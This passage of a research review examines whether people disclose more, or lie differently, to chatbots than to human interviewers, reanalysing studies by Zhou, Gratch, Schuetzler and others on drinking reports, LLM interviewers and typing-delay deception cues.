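Individual experiments this small can easily disagree by chance, so it helps to look at many together. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, reviewed 162 studies that compared artificial partners with human ones who performed equally well. They took 468 results from 146 of these studies and expressed each as Hedges' g, the difference between the groups in standard deviations. A negative value means that the response was weaker with the artificial partner. Some of their averages bear on disclosure:

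| Response | Studies | Average g (95% interval) | I² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-disclosure | 9 | 0.03 (−0.16 to 0.21) | 45% |
| Subjective trust | 25 | −0.11 (−0.23 to 0.01) | 77% |
| Sense of social presence | 9 | −0.28 (−0.52 to −0.05) | 68% |
| Likeability of the partner | 28 | −0.35 (−0.54 to −0.16) | 88% |
| Moral engagement | 8 | −0.38 (−0.48 to −0.27) | 0% |

People found artificial partners less present and less likeable than human ones, but on average they disclosed about as much to them. Zhou and colleagues calculated that the disclosure results were about 11 times more probable if the kind of partner made no difference than if it made one. This is good evidence against a large average effect in either direction. Gratch and colleagues found an effect of about 0.4 on fear, and an equally large effect on disclosure would fall well outside the interval.

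I², in the last column, estimates how much of the variation between results reflects real differences between studies rather than sampling error. At 45%, a fair amount of the variation in disclosure may be real, although the formal test for such differences was not significant (p = 0.109). Because of that test, Zhou and colleagues did not look for circumstances in which people disclose more to machines or to humans. With only nine studies, however, the test could easily have missed real differences. The average of zero could mean that the partner never mattered, or that people told machines more about some things and humans more about others.

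The studies date from 2003 to 2024 and include robots, virtual characters and hidden human operators, so many of them varied appearance along with belief. Appearance clearly affected some responses, such as likeability, where the gap was 0.54 when the partners looked different and an insignificant 0.06 when they looked alike. Participants who only read a description of a partner and imagined the encounter rated the artificial one far lower on relational qualities such as empathy and attentiveness to their needs (g = −0.71), but the difference disappeared when participants dealt with a partner in real time (0.08). Only five studies used imagined encounters, but the result is a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask people whether they would confide in a machine.

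Moral engagement, which covers moral acts and intentions as well as feelings of guilt, had the most consistent results in the table. If people feel less guilty about how they treat a machine, believing that nobody is there could make it easier to lie as well as to confess. A simple count of disclosures would not distinguish lies from confessions.

### Why the results might differ

The results may conflict partly because "human" meant something different in each experiment. For Gratch and colleagues' participants, it meant an unseen stranger in the next room who watched them on a screen and could answer only with recorded lines. Kleinert and colleagues' participants were paired with a fellow student of the same gender who answered the same personal questions, and Warren-Smith's participants talked directly with a research assistant. If a human listener brings both a risk of judgement and a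 hope of being understood, the stranger brought mostly the risk, because they could judge participants but had little means of showing understanding.

This is a plausible way to reconcile the results, but none of these experiments varied only the human's role. A chatbot that is openly a machine can also take on different roles, for example by introducing itself as a stranger or a companion.

The evidence for fear of judgement is the more direct of the two. Gratch and colleagues measured this fear and found less of it among participants who believed they were talking to a computer. Participants also brought it up unprompted. One who believed that the interviewer was automated said that "a human being would be judgmental", while one in the other group wished that nobody had been watching. If fear is responsible, talking to a machine should increase disclosure most among people who worry most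 about judgement. Kang and Gratch found support for this in *Virtual humans elicit socially anxious interactants' verbal self-disclosure*, where socially anxious participants disclosed more in interviews with virtual humans than in interviews with real people on video.

There is weaker evidence that people disclose more because they want to be understood. People felt closer to a partner they believed was human in one experiment and more comforted by one in another, but neither result shows that they disclosed more because they felt understood. Gratch and colleagues tried to hold rapport constant by using the same character throughout, and they collected no data on trust. Kleinert and colleagues measured closeness but not fear of judgement. Since none of these researchers measured both fear of judgement and the wish to be understood in the same people, the data can't show how much each affects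 disclosure or whether they sometimes cancel out.

Another possibility is that it depends on the topic, with people telling shameful facts to machines and feelings to humans. In *Advantages of Virtual Agents over Clinical Psychologists during Comprehensive Mental Health Interviews*, Yokotani, Takagi and Wakashima (2018) had both a virtual agent and a clinical psychologist interview each of 55 Japanese students. The students felt more rapport with the psychologist and told him about more symptoms overall, but they disclosed more sex-related symptoms to the agent.

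The two interviews differed in ways that make the overall count hard to interpret. The psychologist asked about symptoms over the students' whole lives, while the agent asked mainly about current ones, so he had more chances to hear about a symptom. The students still reported more sexual symptoms to the agent, which is more striking given its narrower questions. But the psychologist was a man, and some of the 30 women among the 55 students may have been reluctant to discuss sex with a male stranger. They might have told a female psychologist more.

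Older research on computer questionnaires supports the part of the idea about shame. Gratch and colleagues cite a 1996 meta-analysis by Suzanne Weisband and Sara Kiesler, which found that people disclosed more to computers than in traditional assessments, especially about illegal, unethical or stigmatised behaviour. The part about feelings has less support. People in Lucas's article showed more sadness when they believed they were talking to a machine, and Warren-Smith's participants expressed stronger emotions to D12 than to Sam. Perhaps what matters is whether the disclosure is embarrassing. Looking sad in front of a stranger can be embarrassing, whereas describing a treasured memory to a fellow student usually isn't.

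Kleinert and colleagues measured disclosure and closeness in the same conversations, so their data are most useful for separating the two. The label changed how close people felt but not the proportion of their words that concerned themselves, their emotions or other people. By that measure, at least, a patient can feel distant from a chatbot and still talk about herself as much as she would to a person.

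Kleinert's participants used the same proportion of self-disclosing words whether they believed they were writing to a person or an AI, but they wrote about 8% less to the supposed AI, and so about 8% fewer self-disclosing words in total. This is in line with the longer answers that Warren-Smith's participants gave to Sam. Neither result contradicts the finding that people fear a machine's judgement less, since a long answer can still leave out something embarrassing, such as heavy drinking. None of the experiments that varied only whether the partner was labelled a person or a machine recorded whether participants admitted a particular fact they had reason to hide.

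The clinic's patient may be sure that the chatbot is a program and equally sure that her doctor will read the transcript. These experiments did not isolate the effect of that second belief, because Gratch and colleagues' cover story that a computer ran the interview removed both the human operator and the live audience. They cite survey research suggesting that the live audience matters by itself. An interviewer asks a question aloud, and the respondent writes down the answer and seals it in an envelope. Respondents know that someone will eventually open the envelope, but they answer more honestly than when the interviewer learns the answer immediately. A patient might likewise find it easier to type "ten" to a program at night than to say it to her doctor, even if the doctor will read it in the morning.

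That advantage may not last if the program seems too human. Gratch and colleagues cite a study by Laura Vardoulakis in which patients repeatedly used either a virtual human or a text-based system. Over time, patients gave more socially desirable answers to the virtual human and fewer to the text-based system.

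## Does a more skilled chatbot get more honest answers?

The clinic's two bots, one that seems to listen and one that doesn't, are based on a 2018 experiment by Schuetzler and colleagues. They recruited 198 students from an introductory course at a large American university and randomly assigned each to a face-to-face interview, an online survey or one of four scripted chatbots. The chatbots gave either relevant or generic replies, with or without an animated face. After dropping 33 students who failed attention checks, such as an item telling them to answer "somewhat agree", the researchers analysed the remaining 165.

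### The same questions after different small talk

All four chatbots opened with small talk about classes and hobbies. They asked fixed questions and gave either relevant or generic follow-ups, depending on the bot. The chatbots then asked two questions about drinking and two about diet and exercise. Once the small talk ended, the relevant and generic bots behaved identically.

The best feature of the design is that the relevant bots did not respond to an admission of heavy drinking with any special sympathy or alarm. Any effect of relevance on the answers must therefore come from the impression left by a few lines about hiking or computer science.

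The interview and the survey served as comparisons. One 34-year-old man in professional dress conducted every interview, kept to a script, reacted as little as he could and wrote the answers on a paper form. Students who took the survey sat in a computer lab with privacy screens, as the chatbot users did. The average answers were:

| Question | Interview | Survey | All chatbots | Generic bots | Relevant bots |
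|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinks in a typical week | 3.7 | 5.4 | 5.2 | 5.9 | 4.4 |
| Days drunk in the past month | 1.4 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| Servings of fruit and vegetables yesterday | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Days of exercise in the past week | 3.3 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.5 |

Students interviewed by a person reported about 30% fewer drinks a week than students who used a chatbot or the survey. The chatbots as a group did not differ significantly from the survey, and all three methods produced similar answers on diet and exercise. These results agree with the older research on computer questionnaires. But the same man interviewed every student in the interview group, so we can't separate the effect of a human interviewer from the effect of this particular man, a well-dressed stranger thirteen years older than the average student.

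The comparison between chatbots is cleaner. Students who had chatted with a relevant bot reported 25% fewer drinks a week and 38% fewer days drunk than those who had chatted with a generic one. Schuetzler and colleagues concluded that "the more capable agent receives less accurate information from interviewees". *The Influence of Conversational Agents on Socially Desirable Responding* (Schuetzler, Grimes and colleagues, 2018), a conference paper, reported the same effect, apparently from the same experiment, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence.

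### How firm is the gap?

The evidence for the gap is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Schuetzler and colleagues report one-sided p-values of 0.110 for weekly drinks and 0.019 for days drunk. One-sided p-values count only chance gaps in the predicted direction, so they are half as large as the usual two-sided values. A one-sided test is defensible if a gap in the other direction would have meant nothing. Here, such a gap would have meant that relevance builds trust, a possibility the researchers discuss, so the two-sided values of about 0.22 and 0.04 are fairer.

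The test statistics imply 114 chatbot users, or about 57 for each kind of reply. With groups of that size, the true gap in weekly drinks could plausibly be anything from 3.9 fewer drinks with the relevant bots to 0.9 more. For days drunk, the plausible range is about 0.1 to 3.1 fewer. The gap in days drunk is therefore just statistically significant, while chance could easily have produced the gap in weekly drinks.

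The researchers' main analysis combined the two drinking answers into a single standardised score and adjusted it for age and sex. Leaving out those adjustments, their model was:

drinking score = constant − 0.79 × relevance − 0.32 × face + 0.55 × relevance × face

They report −0.79 as the effect of relevance, with a standard error of 0.36 (p < 0.05). If they coded each feature as 1 when present and 0 when absent, as is usual, −0.79 is the effect only for chatbots without a face. For chatbots with a face, the last term also applies, so the effect is −0.79 + 0.55 = −0.24.

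The standard error of that second number can be calculated from the standard error of the 0.55, which is the difference between the effect with a face and the effect without one. The two effects come from different students, so their squared standard errors add up to the squared standard error of the difference. The reported standard error of the difference is 0.51, so the second number's is √(0.51² − 0.36²), or about 0.36.

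| Chatbot | Effect of relevant replies on drinking score | Plausible range (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Without a face | −0.79 | −1.50 to −0.08 |
| With a face | −0.24 | −0.95 to 0.47 |
| Average of the two | −0.52 | −1.02 to −0.01 |

The difference of 0.55 is well within the range of chance, so it does not show that a face removes the effect. In the table, the average effect is smaller than the headline coefficient and only barely distinguishable from zero. This average is still larger than the raw answers suggest. The gaps in weekly drinks and days drunk are about 0.23 and 0.40 standard deviations, or 0.3 on average. The adjustment for sex may account for some of the discrepancy, since men reported much more drinking.

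The null result for the face is weak for the same reasons. Its coefficient of −0.32 has a standard error of 0.34 and, under the same coding, applies only to the generic bots, so a sizeable effect remains possible. The researchers also assigned the face by session, so that students wouldn't see it on a neighbour's screen, which left fewer independent comparisons than there were students. The face was a looping animation that didn't respond to what students typed, and Schuetzler and colleagues suggest that a better one might have had an effect.

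### Vegetables, and the problem of the yardstick

The health questions were meant to show that relevance changes only embarrassing answers. Relevance had no significant effect on the health answers, but students who had talked to a relevant bot claimed 0.4 more servings of fruit and vegetables. At about 0.27 standard deviations, that gap is slightly larger than the gap in weekly drinks, and it also points in the flattering direction. Neither gap is significant on its own.

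The researchers report that relevance had a significant effect on drinking scores but not on health scores. They do not report a test of the difference between the two effects, which they would need to show that relevance matters more for drinking. In the chatbots without a face, relevance shifted the drinking score by 0.79 in the flattering direction and the health score by 0.05. A rough calculation from the published standard errors puts the p-value for that difference at about 0.08, so the evidence that sensitivity matters is only suggestive.

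It is hard to tell which bot got more truthful answers without a record of what the students actually drank. Schuetzler and colleagues assume that higher reports are more honest. The survey offers a partial check on that assumption because it involved no social presence and so, by their theory, should have drawn the most candid answers. Students reported being drunk on an average of 2.5 days in the survey, 2.6 with the relevant bots, and 4.2 with the generic bots. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that the relevant bots did not suppress reports and that something about the generic bots raised them.

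Relevant replies may have made students hide their drinking, but other explanations also fit the numbers. Students may have found it easier to admit things to an obviously stupid program than to a form, or they may have exaggerated because a bot that ignored what they said amused or irritated them. The figures for weekly drinks don't settle the question, because the survey's 5.4 lies between those for the two kinds of bot, somewhat nearer the generic one. With groups this small, all of these differences may be noise.

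It is also unclear whether relevance caused the effect. When a student mentioned hiking, the relevant bot replied that it had "wanted to try hiking for a while now". When a student mentioned majoring in computer science, it said it loved technology. These replies are relevant, but they also express approval and imply that the bot has a human life. The generic bot's "What else do you enjoy doing?" does neither. Asking the hiker where she hikes would be just as relevant without pretending to share her interest, and it might have had a different effect.

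### Does skill work through social presence?

Schuetzler and colleagues attribute their result to social presence, but they did not report measuring it in this experiment. Support comes from a later series of studies, published in 2020, in which Schuetzler, Grimes and Justin Giboney had 450 participants talk to chatbots of varying conversational skill. Participants perceived the more skilled chatbots as more socially present and more human-like. The researchers separated tailoring replies to the user from varying the wording, which matters because a bot that never repeats itself can seem smarter without following the conversation any better.

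This supports the first half of the explanation, that skill raises social presence. It leaves open whether presence then makes people guarded or trusting.

In *Beyond Words*, Richardson and Schuetzler (2024) used vignettes, short descriptions of a situation that vary from one participant to the next. Conversational relevance generally increased disclosure, a result that leans towards trust, but the benefit disappeared among participants who were prone to socially desirable responding or high in sensitivity.

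This result seems to contradict the 2018 experiment. The two would fit together better if relevance encourages people who have little to hide and has no effect on those who have more. A clinic would then get richer answers from the patients it worries about least. But this doesn't fully explain the difference, because relevance lowered reports of drinking in the 2018 experiment, while here it simply had no effect on the more guarded participants. Participants here also responded to a vignette, so they didn't actually admit anything to anyone. Zhou and colleagues' review of human and artificial partners showed that people can react quite differently to imagined encounters with machines than to real ones.

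In *Application of humanization to survey chatbots*, Rhim and colleagues (2022) gave 59 middle-school-age adolescents a survey through one of two chatbots. The humanised version introduced itself, addressed respondents by name, adapted its response speed and echoed their answers. The adolescents found it more human-like and socially present, spent longer with it and were more satisfied. They also disclosed more about themselves to it, but their answers showed more social desirability bias.

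A respondent can therefore open up and hold back in the same conversation. A teenager might write at length about his friends and then deny ever having cheated on a test. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, describes the increase in bias as slight, so a researcher might accept it in exchange for fuller answers on a harmless subject, but a doctor asking about alcohol has less reason to accept it. The humanised bot combined four features, so the experiment can't show which of them produced which effect, and both estimates are imprecise because there were only 59 respondents.

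### Faces, wording and manner

A chatbot's picture alone can change what people write. *Tell me, what are you most afraid of?* (Stock, Schlögl and Groth, 2023) compared a stylised photo of a person with a robot-like picture and with no picture, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary. People's disclosures were broader and deeper with the human picture than with either alternative, although the researchers had expected people to disclose most to a chatbot with only a slight human resemblance.

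This result may differ from the 2018 null result for the animated face because the two teams measured different things. Stock and colleagues analysed the breadth and depth of conversation, while Schuetzler and colleagues compared reported quantities of alcohol. A picture could make people talk more without making them admit to drinking more. Stock and colleagues suggest instead that a still picture avoids the uncanny valley, the unease people feel at something that looks almost human. A face that loops through the same movements while the user types could plausibly cause that unease.

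Wording seems to shape perceptions more strongly than pictures do. In *The Influence of Anthropomorphic Cues on Patients’ Perceived Anthropomorphism*, about a hundred people judged health chatbots that varied in appearance and used either human-like or machine-like wording. Human-like wording greatly increased social presence. It also raised ratings of how natural, conscious and lifelike the chatbots seemed, from 3.76 to 4.83.

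When the chatbot's wording was machine-like, people found it somewhat more likeable and sociable if it looked moderately human than if it looked less human (4.52 against 4.20). That difference almost disappeared when the wording was human-like. This suggests that removing the portrait from a clinic's fluent chatbot will do little to make using it feel like filling in a form. The experiment measured perceptions, so it doesn't show what patients would tell either version.

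The effect of one human-like feature can also depend on another. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* reports that the same self-disclosure from an agent can increase or reduce intimacy and trust, depending on how human the agent looks. Some of the interaction effects in that experiment were too weak to rely on, but the pattern suggests that the effects of a face, a name and a friendly manner can't simply be added together.

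A warmer manner is not reliably better either. *Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging* (2024) describes an experiment with two job-interview chatbots, one warm and cheerful, the other serious and assertive. People in high-stakes interviews were more willing to confide in the serious one. Applicants may want an interviewer who takes their answers seriously, and a patient describing her drinking may want the same. The paper also cites experiments in which small talk increased rapport and disclosure. Schuetzler and colleagues did not test the effect of small talk, because both their relevant and generic bots used it.

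People's expectations may explain some of these differences. Cox reports that people who see chatbots as tools prefer different social cues from people who see them as conversational partners. A chatty opening might therefore put one patient at ease but seem forced and unwelcome to another, with an average effect near zero. Dolan reports a null result of this kind from the small experiment that introduced one chatbot as Sam and another as D12, in which participants did not find either chatbot significantly more trustworthy.

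Pooled evidence shows that it is easier to improve people's opinion of a chatbot than to change what they do with it. In 25 experiments with health chatbots, published between 2008 and 2023, better communication raised users' evaluations by 0.45 standard deviations. The experiments had 4,525 participants in total. Better communication most often meant empathetic replies, though some experiments used humour, small talk or references to what the user had said earlier. Psychological outcomes such as mood and stress improved by a similar amount (0.49).

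The effect on use was 0.11, with a range of −0.05 to 0.26, so there may be no effect. The use category combines how much people disclosed with outcomes such as their intention to use the chatbot, so there is no separate average for disclosure or honesty. Only one of the 25 experiments had a low risk of bias, and 11 had a high risk. A developer who chooses between two versions of an intake bot by asking patients which they prefer will still tend to pick the more conversational one, but can't tell from those ratings whether its records are accurate.

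### When every reply is relevant

Schuetzler and colleagues had to build relevant replies by hand, one hobby at a time. A language model produces relevant replies to almost anything, so a clinic choosing a chatbot today would struggle to find one that answers "swimming" with a stock phrase. If relevance alone leads people to give answers that make them look better, then nearly every current chatbot has that drawback.

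This effect may not transfer directly to current users. A bot that understood a remark about hiking was unusual in 2018, and students may have felt observed because it surprised them. People who use chatbots every day are not surprised by this. Heyselaar gave a similar explanation for why people are no longer polite to desktop computers. But current users have better reason than those students did to believe that the system has understood an embarrassing answer and could judge them for it.

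A language model also responds to what a patient says about alcohol. If she types "ten", the chatbot may thank her for being open or point out that ten is above the recommended limit, and she will see that reply before she answers the next question. The scripted bots provide no evidence about the effect of such replies, because they all handled the drinking questions the same way. A closer modern equivalent would use one language model for two versions of the same interview, with instructions to respond to each answer in one version and only ask the next question in the other.

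Most research on language models as interviewers compares them with a human interviewer or an ordinary survey, rather than comparing more and less skilled models. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned university students to a text interview with either a trained but non-expert person or a language model, and told them which they would get. The researchers analysed 41 interviews, 20 of them conducted by the model. The model was a small, open one that ran on the researchers' own computers and was much less capable than the best systems of 2026. It asked follow-up questions but took its main questions from a fixed guide, which covered one occasion when the student got academic help and another when the student needed help but didn't ask for it.

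| Average per interview | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 14 | 31 |
| Characters per answer | 150 | 112 |
| Characters in total | 1,968 | 3,244 |
| Specificity of answers (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 3.6 |

The AI interviewer collected about 65% more text in roughly the same time, mainly because it took 3 seconds to produce a question, while the human interviewers took 39. Individual answers did not differ significantly in length or specificity, though the sample was too small to rule out a human advantage of up to about 0.7 points in specificity. Nearly all the answers in both groups were on topic.

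Students could press a button to skip a question, and their use of it is the result that bears most on concealment. Five of the 20 students interviewed by AI pressed it, 22 times in all, and none of the 21 interviewed by a person did. If the type of interviewer made no difference, the chance of a split at least this uneven would be about 2%, before any correction for the number of comparisons. Guven and colleagues count the skips against the AI interviewer, which is reasonable if the aim is to collect as much material as possible.

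The skips could count in the AI interviewer's favour on honesty, because a skipped question leaves a visible gap in the record, whereas a person who feels obliged to answer may give a vague or false reply that looks like any other. Some students in the human-led interviews may have done that. Guven and colleagues suggest that refusing a machine may have fewer social consequences, but also that students may have treated the AI interview more like a survey or grown tired of it. In seven of the 20 AI-led interviews, the model asked all 44 questions that the guide allowed. Only five people skipped questions, which is too few to separate these explanations.

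### Comfort with sensitive questions

Asking for academic help is only mildly embarrassing. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) is closer to the patient's situation because its AI system asked people by phone about personal finances, crime and violence. In follow-up surveys, most respondents said they felt at least as comfortable discussing these topics with an AI interviewer as with a human one. The number who felt more comfortable with the AI rose from none in the first wave of calls to six in the second.

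Comfort is an ambiguous sign of honesty. People may feel comfortable because they could tell the truth without embarrassment, or because the chatbot accepted an evasive answer and moved on. A human interviewer who noticed hesitation and asked again would make the same person less comfortable but might learn more.

Pressing for detail also has risks. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) analyzes the transcripts with the lowest comfort ratings from several AI interviewers. Participants who disclosed little were especially uncomfortable discussing sensitive topics such as discrimination in detail. Some interviewers, particularly InterviewGPT, tended to repeat the same or nearly the same question when an answer seemed insufficient, and participants became frustrated. When someone has deliberately left out details, a well-aimed follow-up means they can no longer avoid the subject politely and must confess,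 refuse or lie. A chatbot that is better at noticing omissions could therefore get more confessions, but also more refusals and lies.

*AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) reports that respondents rated the interviewer above the midpoint of the scale for friendliness, clarity and impartiality, even though they knew it was an artificial agent. It also reports that they responded in different styles by text and by voice, which produced different kinds of data. A finding about typed interviews may therefore not hold for spoken ones, even when the same model asks the same questions.

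### Longer answers and better information

Language models are good at getting people to say more. In an experiment by Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation NORC, 1,800 people took a web survey with chatbots that could probe their open-ended answers. Probing produced more detailed answers but made the respondents' experience slightly worse.

Ohio State University's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* reports a similar gain among 2,243 American adults who discussed immigration and tariffs. Some of them talked to a chatbot that could ask up to three follow-up questions, which drew out more information than a standard survey did. But the conversation may also have influenced their opinions, so an honest answer may not reflect what someone thought beforehand.

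More detail helps only if it includes what the questioner needs. Su, Liu and Hu (2026) tested this in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* by trying to predict people's decisions from their interviews. A language model interviewed 46 adults in writing for about an hour. It asked ten open-ended questions and then three to five follow-ups, which quoted the participant's own words and asked about whatever seemed unclear, emotional or characteristic. The participants then answered 25 questions about dilemmas with no correct solution. A second model read the transcripts and tried to predict those answers.

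To test whether the adaptive questions helped, the researchers also gave 26 of the participants the same four fixed follow-up questions. The predicting model was right 40.2% of the time with the adaptive follow-ups and 39.4% with the fixed ones. The difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 percentage points in favour of the fixed questions to 4 in favour of the adaptive ones. The comparison is fairly strict because the same people answered both sets. It slightly favoured the adaptive questions because they yielded longer exchanges.

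The tie occurred because the interviews barely helped the model's predictions. Across all 46 participants, the model scored 40.0% with the full transcript and 39.2% with no information about the person, while always guessing the most popular answer scored 40.7%. Another model reviewed the wrong predictions and, for 85% of them, found nothing in the transcript that would have distinguished the participant's choice from the alternatives. The transcripts did contain information about the people, since using them to guess participants' Myers-Briggs personality types raised the share of correct guesses from 33% to 54%.

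These findings show that a skilled, attentive interviewer can collect an hour of personal material and miss a fact that someone will later want. A chatbot that gets the patient talking freely about work, swimming and stress still has to ask how much she drinks. The findings don't measure honesty, because a candid participant who never mentions the relevant subject is as hard to predict as an evasive one.

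## Do people lie differently to a more skilled chatbot?

Suppose the patient types "six" when the truth is ten. The clinic's chatbot can't check the number, but the web page it runs on can record how long she waited before typing, where she paused and how often she deleted something. Deception cues are measurable differences between lying and truthful behaviour. A more skilled chatbot might change these cues, and it might also change how often people lie. Researchers have studied these two effects with different experiments.

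### Why a liar might be slow, or might take care not to be

According to the cognitive-load account, lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth, because a liar has to invent an answer, check that it is plausible and keep the truth from slipping out, while a truthful person only has to remember the answer. If so, lies should take longer to produce than true answers, and liars should write less and correct themselves more.

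The communication researchers David Buller and Judee Burgoon set out interpersonal deception theory in 1996. According to the theory, liars manage their words and behaviour more than truthful people do because they are trying to seem credible, and they do so even more as an exchange becomes more interactive, meaning that each party has more chances to react to the other. *Does participation affect deception success* (2001) contrasts an uninterrupted monologue, such as a message on an answering machine, with a dialogue in which the listener can ask questions. A patient can take as long as she likes over a false answer on a form, but if a doctor is waiting for her reply, a long silence might give her away, so she tries to answer at her usual speed.

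Both accounts can be true, since the effort of lying could slow people down while self-control hides the delay. Interpersonal deception theory accepts that inventing a lie takes time, so neither a delay nor the absence of one would refute it. Its prediction that the delay shrinks as the partner becomes more responsive is easier to refute. That prediction was not obvious in advance, because earlier research cited in *Facilitating Natural Conversational Agent Interactions* (Schuetzler, Grimes and colleagues, 2014) found that follow-up questions made liars pause more and wait longer before answering.

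### Lies that took a tenth longer

Derrick, Meservy and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting deceptive chat-based communication using typing behavior and message cues*, built a chatbot to interview people and compared their lies with their truthful answers. According to *Digital deception*, a Brigham Young University news story, more than 100 students at two American universities each answered 30 questions and lied in about half of their answers, as instructed. The researchers collected 1,572 deceptive and 1,590 truthful replies. The lies took longer to write, were shorter and were edited more heavily, as the cognitive-load account predicts.

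Lies took 10% longer than truthful answers. Each student gave both kinds of answer, so slow typists don't distort the comparison. Contrary to prediction, lying had no significant relationship with the variety of words people used. The link between lying and response time also depended on age, so the delay may be larger or smaller in a clinic's patients than in students.

### Twelve pictures and two bots

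The 2014 experiment by Schuetzler and colleagues tested whether the delay depends on the bot. Of the 60 students recruited from an information systems class, the researchers lost three to technical faults and dropped two who admitted they hadn't lied when told to, leaving 55. They randomly assigned each student to a static bot or a responsive one, and their published percentages imply groups of 24 and 31. They told everyone that the chat partner would be either a computer or a human, although it was always a computer.

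Each student saw twelve photographs, alternating between pleasant and unpleasant, which the chat partner supposedly couldn't see. Both bots asked the student to describe each photograph, how they felt about it and what they would do after taking it. The responsive bot also followed each answer with a question chosen by keyword matching. If a student called a picture enjoyable, for example, it asked what about the image made them happy. For three of the unpleasant pictures, an on-screen message told students to answer as if they were looking at something similar but pleasant, such as a happy dog instead of a sickly one.

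Matching keywords was enough to change how students saw the bot. Of those who used the static bot, 79% said it was definitely a computer, compared with 42% of those who used the responsive one. Four students thought the responsive bot was more likely to be human than not. Students also rated the responsive bot more engaging, at 5.0 out of 7 compared with 3.7 for the static one.

A small program in the web page recorded response latency, the time between the end of a question and the start of the answer, along with pauses of at least half a second during typing. The researchers compared each student's lies with their truthful answers about other unpleasant pictures. For latency, they used only the standard questions that both bots asked. They analysed the logarithms of the times, which keeps a few very long delays from dominating the results. Their model for latency was:

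log(latency in milliseconds) = 8.80 + 0.23 × lie − 0.07 × responsive − 0.22 × lie × responsive

Here "lie" is 1 for a lie and 0 for the truth, and "responsive" is 1 for the responsive bot and 0 for the static one. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of the result and dividing by 1,000 gives the time in seconds. For a truthful answer to the static bot, only the 8.80 applies, and e^8.80 is about 6,630 milliseconds, or 6.6 seconds. A lie to the static bot adds 0.23, giving e^9.03, or 8.35 seconds. A lie to the responsive bot uses all four terms, and 8.80 + 0.23 − 0.07 − 0.22 = 8.74, which is about 6.2 seconds. The model for pauses has the same form, with coefficients of 8.13, 0.18, −0.09 and −0.17.

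| Measure | Bot | Truth | Lie | Change when lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before answering | Static | 6.6 s | 8.35 s | 26% longer |
| Delay before answering | Responsive | 6.2 s | 6.2 s | 1% longer |
| Average pause while typing | Static | 3.4 s | 4.1 s | 20% longer |
| Average pause while typing | Responsive | 3.1 s | 3.1 s | 1% longer |

Students who lied to the static bot took almost two seconds longer to begin, while those who lied to the responsive bot began about as quickly as when they told the truth. The difference between the bots is statistically significant for both delays (p = 0.03) and pauses (p = 0.003).

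The sample was only 55 students, though, so the cue may have shrunk rather than disappeared. Based on the published standard errors, the plausible effect of lying ranges from about 10% to 44% slower with the static bot, and from 12% faster to 16% slower with the responsive bot. The range for the responsive bot includes the 10% delay that Derrick and colleagues found. The estimate for pauses is more precise, ranging from about 8% shorter to 10% longer when people lied to the responsive bot.

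### Was it self-control?

Schuetzler and colleagues' interpretation largely follows interpersonal deception theory. In their view, students lying to a bot that ignored what they typed felt free to take their time, while those lying to a bot that seemed to follow the conversation tried to keep up a normal pace. They also suggest that students became more engaged because the bot seemed more engaged. If that were the whole explanation, truthful students should also have answered faster with the responsive bot. They were about 7% faster, but chance could easily have produced that difference.

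Practice, rather than an effort to seem credible, could have removed the delay among users of the responsive bot. This bot asked a follow-up after each standard question, so its users had already elaborated on the imaginary happy dog before they had to say how they felt about it. By the last standard question, they had answered two extra questions about the dog. Comparing only answers to the opening question about each picture, before any follow-up, would help to separate practice from self-control.

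Everyone also lied about the same three pictures. If those were harder to describe than the others, part of the 26% slowdown would be due to the pictures rather than to lying. But this can't explain the difference between the bots, since both groups saw the same pictures.

The responsive bot's questions were both more varied and better fitted to the answers, so either quality might have affected the liars. Schuetzler and Grimes later separated the two qualities, but they measured how people perceived the chatbots, not how people lied to them.

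*The effect of conversational agent skill on user behavior during deception* (Schuetzler, Grimes and Giboney, 2019), by three of the four researchers behind the 2014 study, again found that deception cues varied with a chatbot's conversational skill. More skill led users to behave strategically in ways that made their lies harder to detect. The researchers concluded that making a chatbot more human-like may be counterproductive if the aim is to catch people lying. This strengthens the 2014 result, although a replication by an unconnected team would strengthen it more.

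A faster pace could also help the questioner. The 2014 paper suggests that people who feel they must answer promptly have less time to make up a careful lie, so they may give themselves away through what they write. The researchers did not test this by judging the quality of the lies. If they are right, a responsive bot would make timing less useful for detecting lies and the words more useful.

This evidence doesn't show whether people lie more or less to a skilled chatbot. Every student in the 2014 analysis followed on-screen instructions to lie about the same three pictures, so the bot had no influence on how often they lied. In the experiment on underreported drinking, students decided for themselves what to admit, but nobody knew which answers were false.

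Unlike the patient, the students were also lying on instruction, with nothing to gain by succeeding and nothing to fear if they failed. Higher stakes could make a liar more anxious and therefore slower, or more careful to keep a normal pace, and Schuetzler and colleagues say that future research should test the effect of motivation. Describing an imaginary dog also requires inventing several sentences, while the patient only has to type "six" and may have given other doctors that answer before. The mental effort that delayed responses in the laboratory might therefore hardly arise.

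### From a group difference to a verdict on one person

People differ so much in how quickly they type that even a reliable difference in average delay between lies and truths can be nearly useless for judging a particular answer. The standard errors from the 2014 experiment imply that students' typical truthful delays had a standard deviation of roughly 0.37 on the log scale. A truthful student who was one standard deviation slower than average therefore took about 45% longer than the average student, whereas lying added only 26%, even with the static bot.

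A detector that compared each student's delays on several answers with the group average would be right about 62% of the time. It would do better by comparing them with the student's own delays on earlier answers. A clinic could do the same by starting with questions that nobody has a reason to lie about, but it would still have to allow for a patient who hesitates because she is counting her drinks or because someone has walked into the room.

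Cooper, Pollina and colleagues (2017), in *Verbal response time and duration indices of deception in humans*, tested this kind of detector on spoken answers. At a mock security checkpoint, a computer-generated interviewer asked people yes-or-no questions. Some of them had taken part in a simulated crime. The researchers built a statistical model from the response times and answer lengths of 90 people, then tested it on 127 others. It classified 75 of them (59.1%) correctly.

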